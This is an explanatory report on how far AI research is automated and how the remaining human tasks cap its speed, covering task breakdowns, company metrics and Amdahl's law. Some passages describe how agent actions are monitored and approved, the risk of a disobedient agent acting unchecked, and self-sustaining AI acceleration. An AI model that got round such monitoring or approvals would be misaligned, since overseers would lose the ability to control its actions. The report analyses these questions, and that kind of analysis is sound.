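# Partly automated AI research: how the remaining human work limits its speed

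## AI research as a set of tasks

AI research, which companies usually call AI R&D, is the work of making AI systems more capable, or cheaper to build and run. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, now hand a growing part of it to AI agents and do the rest themselves. These agents are programs built around a language model that can write and run code, check the results and work for hours with little instruction. How fast research can go now depends on which parts of the work AI takes over and how those parts are connected.

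### One project, from question to result

Suppose a researcher wonders whether a different form of attention (the mechanism by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another) would save computing power without making the model worse. She first decides whether the question is worth some weeks of her time and a share of the company's computers. She then designs an experiment, choosing which small models to train with and without the change and what difference in score would persuade her. She writes the code and fixes it when it crashes, usually several times. She starts the training runs, which take hours or days, and monitors them for faults. When the results arrive, she judges whether the saving is real or the result of a bug. Then she drops the idea, tries it on a larger model, or proposes it for the company's next system.

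| Step | Human labour | Waiting for computers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Short, but the rest of the project hangs on it | None |
| Design the experiment | Moderate | Little |
| Write and debug the code | Long | Short test runs |
| Run the experiment | Scheduling, watching for faults | Most of the elapsed time |
| Read the result | Moderate, and hard to hurry | Little, unless extra tests are necessary |
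| Decide what to do next | Short | None |

The eight researchers and engineers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) described their work as a similar loop. All of them found engineering and debugging time-consuming, and one estimated that a fairly complex method takes about five rounds of debugging. Six stressed how much a project depends on planning, though they seemed to spend little dedicated time on it. A bug or an odd result also starts a smaller loop within the main one, with its own hypothesis and experiment. Eight interviews from 2024 are weak evidence of how researchers spend their time today, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists nearly the same steps. It adds that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

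The mix of labour and waiting depends on the project. Owen's interviewees who ran small experiments barely mentioned the work of running them, while those who trained large models described it as a serious challenge. AI systems now wait for people too. According to a figure from Anthropic cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), sessions with its model Claude are idle about 80% of the time, until a person responds.

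Epoch AI, a research institute, gives a finer inventory in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks. It divides AI research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and these into more than sixty tasks, splitting a task wherever AI might plausibly take over one piece much earlier than another. The list is based on how people work now. Epoch AI concedes that it may become outdated, because an AI doing research might never need to write a summary memo for colleagues and might make progress in ways that no human workflow includes.

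### The automated share

A research task is one kind of work that AI research needs, such as choosing an experiment, writing its code or judging its result. The automated share, α, is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do without a person, weighted by the hours people would need for each task. For example, if AI could do only coding and debugging without a person, and those tasks would take up half of all human research hours, α would be 0.5. The human-only share is 1 − α, and full automation means α = 1.

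α is harder to measure than to define, partly because automation comes in degrees. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). At level 4, where AI "leads", a person still supervises, corrects the course and approves the output, so Anthropic's statement that Claude leads 26% of its AI research work does not mean that α is 0.26 in the strict sense. Tests of AI systems also cover the tasks unevenly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) observes that current evaluations mostly concern software engineering, so a rising score may be strong evidence that AI is better at writing code but almost no evidence that it is better at choosing research questions.

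Timesheets can also mislead by leaving out the work that AI agents took over. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) breaks down the roughly 80 hours that one researcher spent over ten days on a project about generating exam questions, in which AI agents produced all the content. Building and operating the pipeline took 52.5% of those hours, and framing the problem took 10%. The breakdown doesn't include the time a person would have needed to write the content, and nobody can calculate α without that figure.

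### Three uses of computing power

AI research uses computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute produces the finished model that a company releases or uses. Experimental compute powers trial runs like those in the attention project. Inference compute runs existing models, including the agents that write the researcher's code. The same chips can often do any of these jobs, so a company that runs more AI researchers has less compute left for the experiments they propose, unless it gets more chips.

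In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 R&D compute for final training runs and 90% for experimental compute, which includes any training that did not directly shape a public product. They found no public data on the share of spending that goes to inference. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months, but the current share is unknown without the starting share.

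Training compute can also be used to measure what research achieves. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute doubles A. If the attention method that uses less compute works and the saving holds up in large models, A rises. Cunningham and colleagues propose a simple measure based on the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, at predicting text. By that measure, A grew by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They note that a fuller measure would also include what models can do in use and account for improvements that help more at one scale than at another.

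A company can get a better model by improving the training recipe or by using the old recipe in a bigger run. Only the recipe depends directly on research, which matters for estimating how much faster AI as a whole will improve if research speeds up.

### Faster tasks, more effort, faster progress

Research effort (R) is the combined input of people and AI systems to research. Cunningham and colleagues also include experimental compute, so they can treat R as the only input to algorithmic improvements. Pistillo and colleagues report OpenAI figures from November 2026 showing that its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. An hour of agent time may be worth more or less than an hour of a researcher's, and agents do far more of some tasks than of others, so these figures don't imply that R was 6.7 times what the people alone would supply.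 To estimate the growth of R, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. This works if companies divide their money sensibly, so that an extra dollar buys about as much research from one input as from another.

A speedup is how many times faster something goes with AI than without it, and much confusion comes from not saying what that something is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine software upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours, while such work normally takes two to three days. Counting eight-hour days, that is a speedup of eight to twelve times on one debugging task, from which we can infer little about how much sooner the next model will arrive.

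Speeding up one task can speed up a whole project by much less. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, not counting the time experiments take to run, and 50 of those hours go to coding and debugging. If AI does the coding and debugging ten times faster, that work takes 5 hours, during which the researcher waits. The project then takes 55 hours, so the same staff can complete 100/55, or about 1.8, times as many projects. If the company has enough compute for all of their experiments, its research effort is also about 1.8 times what it was.

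Progress rises less than proportionally with effort, because teams pursue the same ideas and the extra projects tend to be less promising. Suppose that the pace of algorithmic improvement rises with the square root of effort. An effort speedup of 1.8 then speeds up algorithmic improvement by a factor of √1.8, or about 1.35. If half of AI progress had been coming from better algorithms and half from growth in training compute, which continues as before, AI progress speeds up by the average of 1.35 and 1, or a little under 1.2. The square root and the even split are assumptions, and other values would give other results. One company could have a task speedup of 10, an effort speedup of 1.8 and a progress speedup of 1.2 in the same month, and a press report could accurately quote any of them.

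OpenAI reports that its staff contribute code faster and run more experiments, but warns that the overall pace of progress probably will not increase as much as those counts. In 2024, Owen wrote that it was unclear how automating single tasks would affect whole projects, citing compute shortages as one reason.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The made-up case stops after one round, but the process could repeat. Better algorithms yield a more capable AI, which may do more of the next project, and that may yield better algorithms sooner. Most people who use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) mean some loop like this, but they disagree about how much of it must be in place before the term applies.

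The economist Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person "could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, popularized the term "recursive self-improvement". Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, notes that Yudkowsky was writing in 2008 about a single AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Lermen distinguishes this from a company whose agents help train a separate, later model, and thinks the difference changes some of the main consequences.

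Most current writers on recursive self-improvement have the company in mind, but they define the term differently. Two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sorted the usages in a note for METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's definition requires a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Jack Clark, a co-author of that definition, has since allowed for two versions, a "maximalist" one along those lines and a "prosaic" one in which the productivity of AI companies merely compounds. A survey of the technical literature, *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous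 Research Loops* (2026), places systems along a continuum of autonomy instead of setting a cut-off.

These authors are partly answering different questions. Feedback concerns whether the output of research goes back into research, which it arguably does for most technologies. Engineers, for example, have long used computers to design computers. Autonomy concerns who does the work, and acceleration concerns whether the rate of progress is rising. A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the others. An AI that could replace every human researcher at equal cost might still fail to speed up progress for long if ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, or if compute runs short. Cunningham and colleagues disagree with Good's "unquestionably" on this point, and their case is convincing because Good's argument doesn't account for the difficulty of the next improvement.

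They therefore don't use the phrase as a technical term and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, as this report does from here on. The term means AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in the number of human researchers or in computing hardware, and is sometimes called a software intelligence explosion. If a company froze its staff and its chips, and algorithmic efficiency then doubled in twelve months, next in ten and next in eight, the acceleration would be sustaining itself. If the doublings instead took twelve, fifteen and nineteen months, the feedback might be real but too weak to sustain acceleration.

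In reality, staff and chips are not frozen, which makes the record of progress hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies has been growing two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold, so progress could speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Even a self-sustaining acceleration could run for a while on the kinds of improvement that AI is good at finding, then stall when the other kinds begin to limit overall progress.

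Such an acceleration is easiest to picture at α = 1, where no step requires a person. No company has reported reaching that point, but every leading company has automated some of its research, so its α is above 0. This report is about what happens between no automation and full automation.

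## Which research tasks AI does and which people still do

AI companies publish figures for how much of their research AI does, but the figures count different things. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, observes that there is no agreed measure of how much AI research is automated and that each developer reports its own statistics. Depending on the measure, one laboratory can truthfully report 10% or 90% for the same month.

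### One laboratory, several shares

In a hypothetical laboratory, researchers together work 1,000 hours a month. Agents now write and debug its code, and people do most of the other work. The researchers still work 1,000 hours because they use the time saved on coding to design, watch and check more experiments.

| Research task | Who does most of it now | Human hours before AI | Human hours now |
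|---|---|---|---|
| Choose questions | People | 50 | 150 |
| Design experiments | People | 150 | 250 |
| Write code | AI | 300 | 40 |
| Debug code | AI | 200 | 60 |
| Watch runs | People | 100 | 150 |
| Check results | People | 150 | 300 |
| Decide what to do next | People | 50 | 50 |

AI does two of the seven tasks, or 29%. Those two tasks took 500 of the 1,000 hours that people worked before AI, or 50%, and they take 100 of the 1,000 hours that people work now, or 10%. Suppose that agents write 90% of the lines of code, while people write the rest in short scripts for checking results. Suppose also that a researcher's time costs $200 an hour and that the agents use $300,000 of inference compute a month. The two tasks then account for $320,000 of the $500,000 total cost, or 64%.

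A count of tasks depends on how finely the work is divided. If the laboratory listed debugging as three tasks, AI would do four out of nine, or 44%, with no change in what anyone does. Real task lists have this problem too. Market Business News's *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* describes a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and wrote 202 task descriptions, 79 of which had no counterpart in O*NET. Switching to the new lists raised some estimates of exposure to AI and lowered others.

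Weighting tasks by the hours people work on them now has a worse fault, which also makes timesheets misleading. A task that needs no human time gets no weight, so the share of fully automated work would always be zero, however much AI did. Weighting by cost has a different weakness because the result changes with prices. If the price of inference compute halved, the laboratory's 64% would fall to 49% even though its agents did exactly the same work.

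The automated share α is calculated from the hours people would need to do the work, because those are the hours automation could save. In this laboratory α is at most 0.5, and in fact lower, because people still spend 100 hours a month briefing the agents and sorting out their mistakes.

AI's share of the work also depends on which work is counted. Suppose the agents write and debug five times as much code as people used to. People would have needed 2,500 hours for that, and they now spend 900 hours on the other five tasks, so AI's share of today's work would be 74%. But much of the extra code is work that the laboratory would never have paid people to do. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and the company would probably not have assigned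 anyone to it. A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. That seems too harsh if the fraction is calculated for the mix of work done before automation, which is the mix that matters for how much time AI can save.

### What Anthropic and Google count

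The most detailed attempt to rate research as a whole is the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which the company introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It covers 378 task categories, weighted by staff time. Anthropic's own models rate each category on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the evidence comes from internal work records such as Slack messages.

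Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher and none was at level 5. At level 3, AI does large chunks under close human direction, and at level 5 it works on its own. Anthropic's α could therefore range from zero, if only level 5 counts as automated, to more than 90%, if everything from level 3 up counts. Zero is probably too low, because a category in which a person approves the final output can contain smaller tasks that Claude does alone.

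The jump from 1% to 26% may overstate Claude's progress. Many categories may have been just below level 4 in February, so a modest improvement could have moved many of them up at once. Claude models rated work by Claude models and may have been too generous, and written records cover debugging better than they cover ideas people have away from work. But if Anthropic weights the categories by recent staff time, those that Claude has taken over most will have lost weight, as coding did in the invented laboratory, and 26% would understate how much of the old work Claude leads.

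*Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers found they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude. Six months later, by the index, Claude led less than 1%. The drop surely comes from a difference in what was measured, not from Claude getting worse. The engineers were mostly thinking of tedious jobs within their own work, while the index rates whole categories of research.

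The only thorough outside examination of Anthropic's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people remain in control of the process and use AI largely as a research assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. That fits an index with a lot of work at levels 3 and 4 and none at level 5. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot verify much of the assessment.

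Companies report the share of code more often, probably because it is easy to count. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. Its leaders' higher estimate, 90% or more, also counts scripts and experimental code. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, according to the filing for the company's planned share sale, as reported by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers reviewed and accepted it. That figure is now two years old and is useful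 mainly because its definition explicitly includes human acceptance.

Anthropic has also published figures on hours and money. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents employees direct were running for six hours for every hour employees worked. They assumed a 40-hour week for people and added up the running time of all agents and their sub-agents, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. Like OpenAI's workdays of agent time, these hours are not equivalent to human work (Diario TI, *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*). Rai reports that the value of Anthropic's internal Claude use first exceeded its monthly personnel expenses in April. That calculation prices Claude at what customers pay and leaves out the shares that staff receive, and both choices raise the value of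 Claude use relative to personnel expenses.

| What somebody might call AI's share at Anthropic | Date in 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research work that AI does on its own | August | 0% | Raj |
| Research work that AI leads | August | 26% | Mint |
| Research work in which AI does at least large chunks | August | Over 90% | Raj |
| Lines merged into production code | May | Over 80% | Anthropic |
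| Contributions to the codebase | September | Over 90% | Rai |
| Logged hours, interactive agents and employees together | August | About 86% | Wilmers and colleagues |
| Claude use at list price plus personnel expenses | April | Over 50% | Rai |

The last three rows cover more than research, and the shares of hours and money follow from the reported ratios by simple arithmetic.

### Why 80% of the code is not 80% of the research

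Much research work, such as choosing a question, reading a result or dropping an idea, produces little or no code. In the invented laboratory, writing code took 300 of 1,000 hours before AI. If agents wrote 80% of the lines, and those lines would have taken a person as long to write, on average, as the rest, this would free at most 24% of the original hours. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, since people tend to hand over the easy parts first.

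AI's share of lines can also rise without people writing less, if the AI adds a lot of low-value code to what they already write. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times the old daily total. Some of the remainder is not handwritten, and one employee reported writing no code for about five months, so people at Anthropic most likely do write much less than before, but the 80% figure alone isn't enough to show this.

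Writing a line of code is also different from being responsible for what it does. Anthropic's engineers direct and review code that they no longer type. If an engineer spends a morning working out what to ask Claude for and an afternoon deciding whether to accept the result, every line still counts as Claude's.

### Choosing questions and experiments

"Research taste" is researchers' term for the ability to pick promising questions and to notice early that an approach is a dead end. Anthropic says people still have an advantage in it, and has tried to measure part of it.

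The company reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. For each one, it showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, won 64%.

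The 64% figure doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researcher, because Anthropic picked moments at which the researcher had gone wrong. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every moment in research were of one of these two kinds, researchers would have to go wrong in about two-thirds of them for the model to win half of the comparisons overall. The trend across models is more informative than the level, because the models were all tested on the same moments. However, the judge was a Claude model, which may favour the way newer Claude models reason. The test also concerns small choices, made after somebody had already decided that the problem deserved a session.

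Anthropic has also given agents a larger share of the work, on the problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. When agents have a single score to improve, they can try many ideas and keep whatever works, so taste matters less than it does in most research.

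When the goal is looser, the AI's ideas become a weak point. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025 they gave it only the broad theme of a conference workshop and submitted three of its papers there. One scored above the average threshold for acceptance, at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. The system's common failures include "naive or underdeveloped ideas". People also filtered its output at every stage, partly by whether the idea suited the workshop. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with others and at a greater total cost. That is true, but someone would still have had to pick those three out from the rest.

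Models have improved a lot since then, so the experiment is a poor guide to what they can do now. METR's latest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), but none met the standard on work that calls for judgement instead of a checkable answer.

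How much this matters depends on how research advances. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude does well. This is plausible for experiments that need little compute, because an agent can make up for mediocre taste by running more of them. It is less convincing for large training runs, where a company can make only a few attempts and a bad choice wastes weeks of compute. Anthropic also suggests that taste may be another capability that AI lacks at first and later acquires. The rise from 51% to 64% is consistent with that, but five months of data on small choices is limited evidence.

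### Checking results

Agents can finish all the engineering in a project without answering the research question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two projects in which agents were given research questions from unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and people who have already answered a question their own way may judge a different answer harshly. Still, both projects would have counted as successes under a measure of automation based only on engineering.

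AI could do the checking too. Yamada and colleagues built an automated reviewer and compared its verdicts with the decisions of a leading machine learning conference. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a reviewer's accuracy on papers that the conference accepted and its accuracy on papers that the conference rejected. The program reached 69%, or 66% on papers too recent to have been in its training data. Human reviewers reached 66% in a similar exercise at another conference, but they made different errors. The program accepted 45% of the papers that it should have rejected, while the human reviewers accepted only 17% of such papers but rejected 52% of those that they should have accepted. A laboratory that used such a program to decide which results to build on would miss few good ones but would build on many bad ones.

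At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed code change before it joins the codebase. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had let through and that caused past incidents on the company's public website.

People can't easily compensate by reading everything AI produces, because there is too much of it. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read all their agents' output.

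Some of this reading may have become less necessary. Diario TI reports that Wilmers and colleagues found no difference between human and agent code on several indicators of later correction or deletion, though the researchers concede that these indicators do not capture every aspect of quality. Checking is also easy to automate when success can be measured mechanically. For example, Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a piece of training code while passing fixed correctness tests, so no person needs to judge each attempt. Claude now speeds up the code far more than a skilled researcher can in four to eight hours.

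A drop in the hours people spend checking AI output could mean that the output has become more trustworthy, or that people have stopped looking closely. Inc. Russia cites a Drexel University professor who warns that when a system works reliably for months, its users learn that checking rarely changes the outcome. They get into the habit of accepting its output, and then have to step in when it fails.

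### Rescuing stuck agents

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The figure excludes tasks that failed. An intervention might be a one-line answer or a complete change of approach, and these take very different amounts of a researcher's time. But even a short one requires somebody who understands the task to be available. If an agent gets stuck at two in the morning and nobody looks until nine, the project loses seven hours waiting for perhaps one minute of human work.

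Anthropic staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude steadily less often over the past year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without needing corrections in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges success here too, and the mix of tasks changes over time. Still, the gain is large enough that a fair amount of error by the judge would not change its direction.

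The trend is milder among customers of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The Decoder reports that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, and the growth came from a few people who let the agent work alone for much longer.

Better agents need less human help on any given task, but companies respond by giving them longer and harder tasks. The number of human interventions per day could therefore stay level even while agents improve quickly. The remaining interventions may also be harder. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realize they have lost track of what they were doing. An engineer who has only supervised an agent lacks the head start that comes from having written the code, and may first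 have to find out what the agent did.

### Approvals that companies keep on purpose

Companies could keep people in some steps even if AI were able to do them. A laboratory may want a named person to approve a large training run or a change to its security systems, so that someone is accountable and a faulty or disobedient agent cannot act unchecked. On Epoch AI's scale, a task whose output a person must approve fits level 4 however capable the agent is, so a company that required approval for every task would report no work at level 5.

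Anthropic's agents already take too many actions for people to approve each one. The company analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026. Spending ten seconds on each would have taken about 17,000 people working full time for the month, and Anthropic has a little over 3,500 employees. Software checks the actions instead. Mint describes an online monitor that checks every action before the agent carries it out, and which blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

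So people now approve only exceptions rather than each action. Users outside the company also seem to be shifting from giving permission in advance to watching for trouble. According to The Decoder, as they gain experience with Claude Code, the share of sessions in which they let it act without asking rises from about 20% to over 40%, but they also interrupt it more often.

Approvals could also increase. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations verify its safety practices and report incidents. It expects people to put most of their effort into oversight and verification even if AI systems come to design their own successors. How long this work remains human-only depends on what companies and governments decide, so it can't be predicted from trends in AI capabilities.

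### New work that automation creates

Automation has often changed people's work instead of reducing it. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, draws on cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew out of safety science in the early 1980s, when computers began to control dangerous machinery. The field's central idea is that new automation changes what human operators do and gives them some tasks that nobody had before.

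Work at AI companies now includes building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 10% of interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026. Since people use Claude for these tasks, AI already does some of the work of managing AI.

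People's work has also grown in more familiar ways. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that Anthropic's staff spend about 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Growth in staff explains part of the increase, but Inc. Russia reports a 16% rise even among technical employees who do not manage others. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed about 200 employees of an American technology company for eight months and found that AI tools made work more intense, according to Transformer's *AI power users can't stop grinding*. For example, employees who were not engineers started to write software with AI, and engineers had to clean it up.

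Besides taking on new tasks, people spend the time that automation frees on more of their old ones. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the last 10% of a job "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". Anthropic employees told Inc. Russia something similar: strategic work that used to take a fifth of their time is becoming 90% of the job. If that is right, the rest of the job is falling from 80% of their hours to 10%. AI could then have taken over most of the job if tasks are weighted by the old hours, but it would seem to have taken over very little if they are weighted by the new ones.

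A fixed list of old tasks would miss meta-work, so α could approach 1 on that list while people worked full time on supervision. This is a bigger problem if supervision grows in step with the number of agents. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, or roughly eight for each employee, including the many who do no research. If every agent needed ten minutes of attention a day, supervising them would take 625 people working eight hours each, and that number would double if the number of agents did. Monitoring that sends people 50 cases out of 100,000 can expand with much less extra human time, provided that it picks the right 50. The rise in meta-work from 10% to 22% of sessions suggests that, so far, companies have added agents faster than they have reduced the supervision each one needs.

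## Amdahl's law and the ceiling set by unautomated steps

A research project still has to wait for the steps that people do, however quickly AI agents work. Computer designers faced a similar limit in the 1960s, when some hoped to speed up computers by making many processors work at once. Amdahl's law, which came out of the debate over this approach, gives a first estimate of how much the human steps limit the speed of research.

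### From parallel computers to a formula

Gene Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, argued against relying on many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in everyday use were for what he called data management housekeeping, and this share had hardly changed in ten years. These instructions seemed to have to run in sequence, so extra processors could not share them. Amdahl thought that a system built for a single purpose might halve the housekeeping but almost certainly could not cut it to a third. If 20% of the original work must still run in sequence, unlimited processors for the rest can make the whole job at most five times faster. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times.

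His paper has no equations, but the formula that now carries his name takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a job takes 1 unit of time, and a fraction f of that time goes to work that a new tool does s times faster. That work now takes f/s. The rest still takes 1 − f, so the whole job takes (1 − f) + f/s, and

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In the earlier 100-hour project, f was 0.5 and s was 10, so the formula gives a speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If coding and debugging took no time, f/s would be zero and the speedup would be 1/(1 − f), or 2.

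| Fraction sped up (f) | Speedup of the whole, s = 10 | s = 100 | Unlimited s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When half of the research is automated (f = 0.5), a tenfold speedup of the automated tasks yields most of the possible gain, so making the AI even faster adds little. When f is 0.99, the same speedup yields less than a tenth of the possible gain. A company that has automated half of its research therefore gains more from automating further tasks than from faster agents, while one that has automated nearly all of it can gain a lot from either.

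In AI research, f corresponds to the automated share α. With unlimited AI labour, the formula gives 1/(1 − α), called the human ceiling. This is the most research effort possible at a given automated share, as a multiple of what people would supply without AI. Halving the human-only share, 1 − α, doubles the ceiling, so the same increase in α raises the ceiling more when α is closer to 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the ceiling from 2 to 2.5, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from 5 to 10.

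The invented laboratory whose researchers work 1,000 hours a month shows how lopsided this is. Suppose AI takes over its tasks in the order below and then does each one without human help.

| AI takes over | Old human hours | Human-only share afterwards | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 500 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Watching runs | 100 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Checking results | 150 | 0.25 | 4 |
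| Designing experiments | 150 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Deciding what to do next | 50 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Choosing questions | 50 | 0 | None |

Automating the first 500 hours of work doubles the ceiling on speed. Near the end, automating the 50 hours spent deciding what to do next doubles it again. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its work with little speedup and then accelerate sharply, without any sudden improvement in AI. But the last tasks are probably last because they are hard to automate. Amdahl similarly argued that nobody would have left the bottlenecks in computers if they had been easy to remove, though he also noted that engineers had overcome each obstacle so far.

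### The assumptions behind the ceiling

Amdahl's law compares two ways of doing the same job, so it assumes that every project still needs as much design, code and checking as before. It also assumes that more of one step can't make up for less of another, which is often too strict for research, as the next section discusses.

The fraction f is measured against the working time before automation. Once AI does the coding in the 100-hour project, the project takes 55 hours, of which coding takes 5. Measured against those 55 hours, speeding up coding further can make the project at most 1.1 times faster. This limit leaves out the 1.8-fold speedup that the researcher has already gained. The two factors multiply to 2, the original ceiling.

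Moving freed researchers to the remaining steps does not raise the ceiling of 1/(1 − α), because the formula already assumes that people spend every freed hour on the next project. Suppose ten researchers spend half their time on coding and half on other work. If AI takes over the coding, all ten can do twice as much of the other work. AI supplies twice as much code to match, and the company completes twice as many projects, as the formula predicts for α = 1/2. The gain can easily be smaller. If five of the ten had done all the coding and could do nothing else, the other five would be as busy as before, and the company would complete no more projects.

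Adding people also speeds up only the work they can divide among themselves. Ten researchers can read ten results at once, but they can't make one decision in a tenth of the time, and may well take longer than one person would. AI researchers could have the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* outlines how limits on working in parallel could slow a self-sustaining acceleration, or prevent it if they are severe enough, even after AI has taken over all research.

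### When a faster tool changes the job

Twenty-one years after Amdahl's paper, results from Sandia National Laboratories seemed to contradict his law. Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) described three scientific programs that ran on a computer with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work in these programs had to run in sequence, so by Amdahl's formula they should have run roughly 110 to 200 times faster than on one processor. Gustafson reported speedups of 1,016, 1,020 and 1,021.

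He explained that when scientists get a faster computer, they choose a finer grid or more time steps and let the program run for about as long as before, rather than run the same problem in less time. The parallel part of the work grows with the number of processors, while the sequential part, such as loading the program, stays roughly the same. If s′ and p′ are the shares of time that the parallel computer spends on sequential and parallel work, and N is the number of processors, a single processor would take s′ + p′N times as long to run the same enlarged problem. This ratio is the scaled speedup, which is about 1,019 when s′ is 0.5% and N is 1,024.

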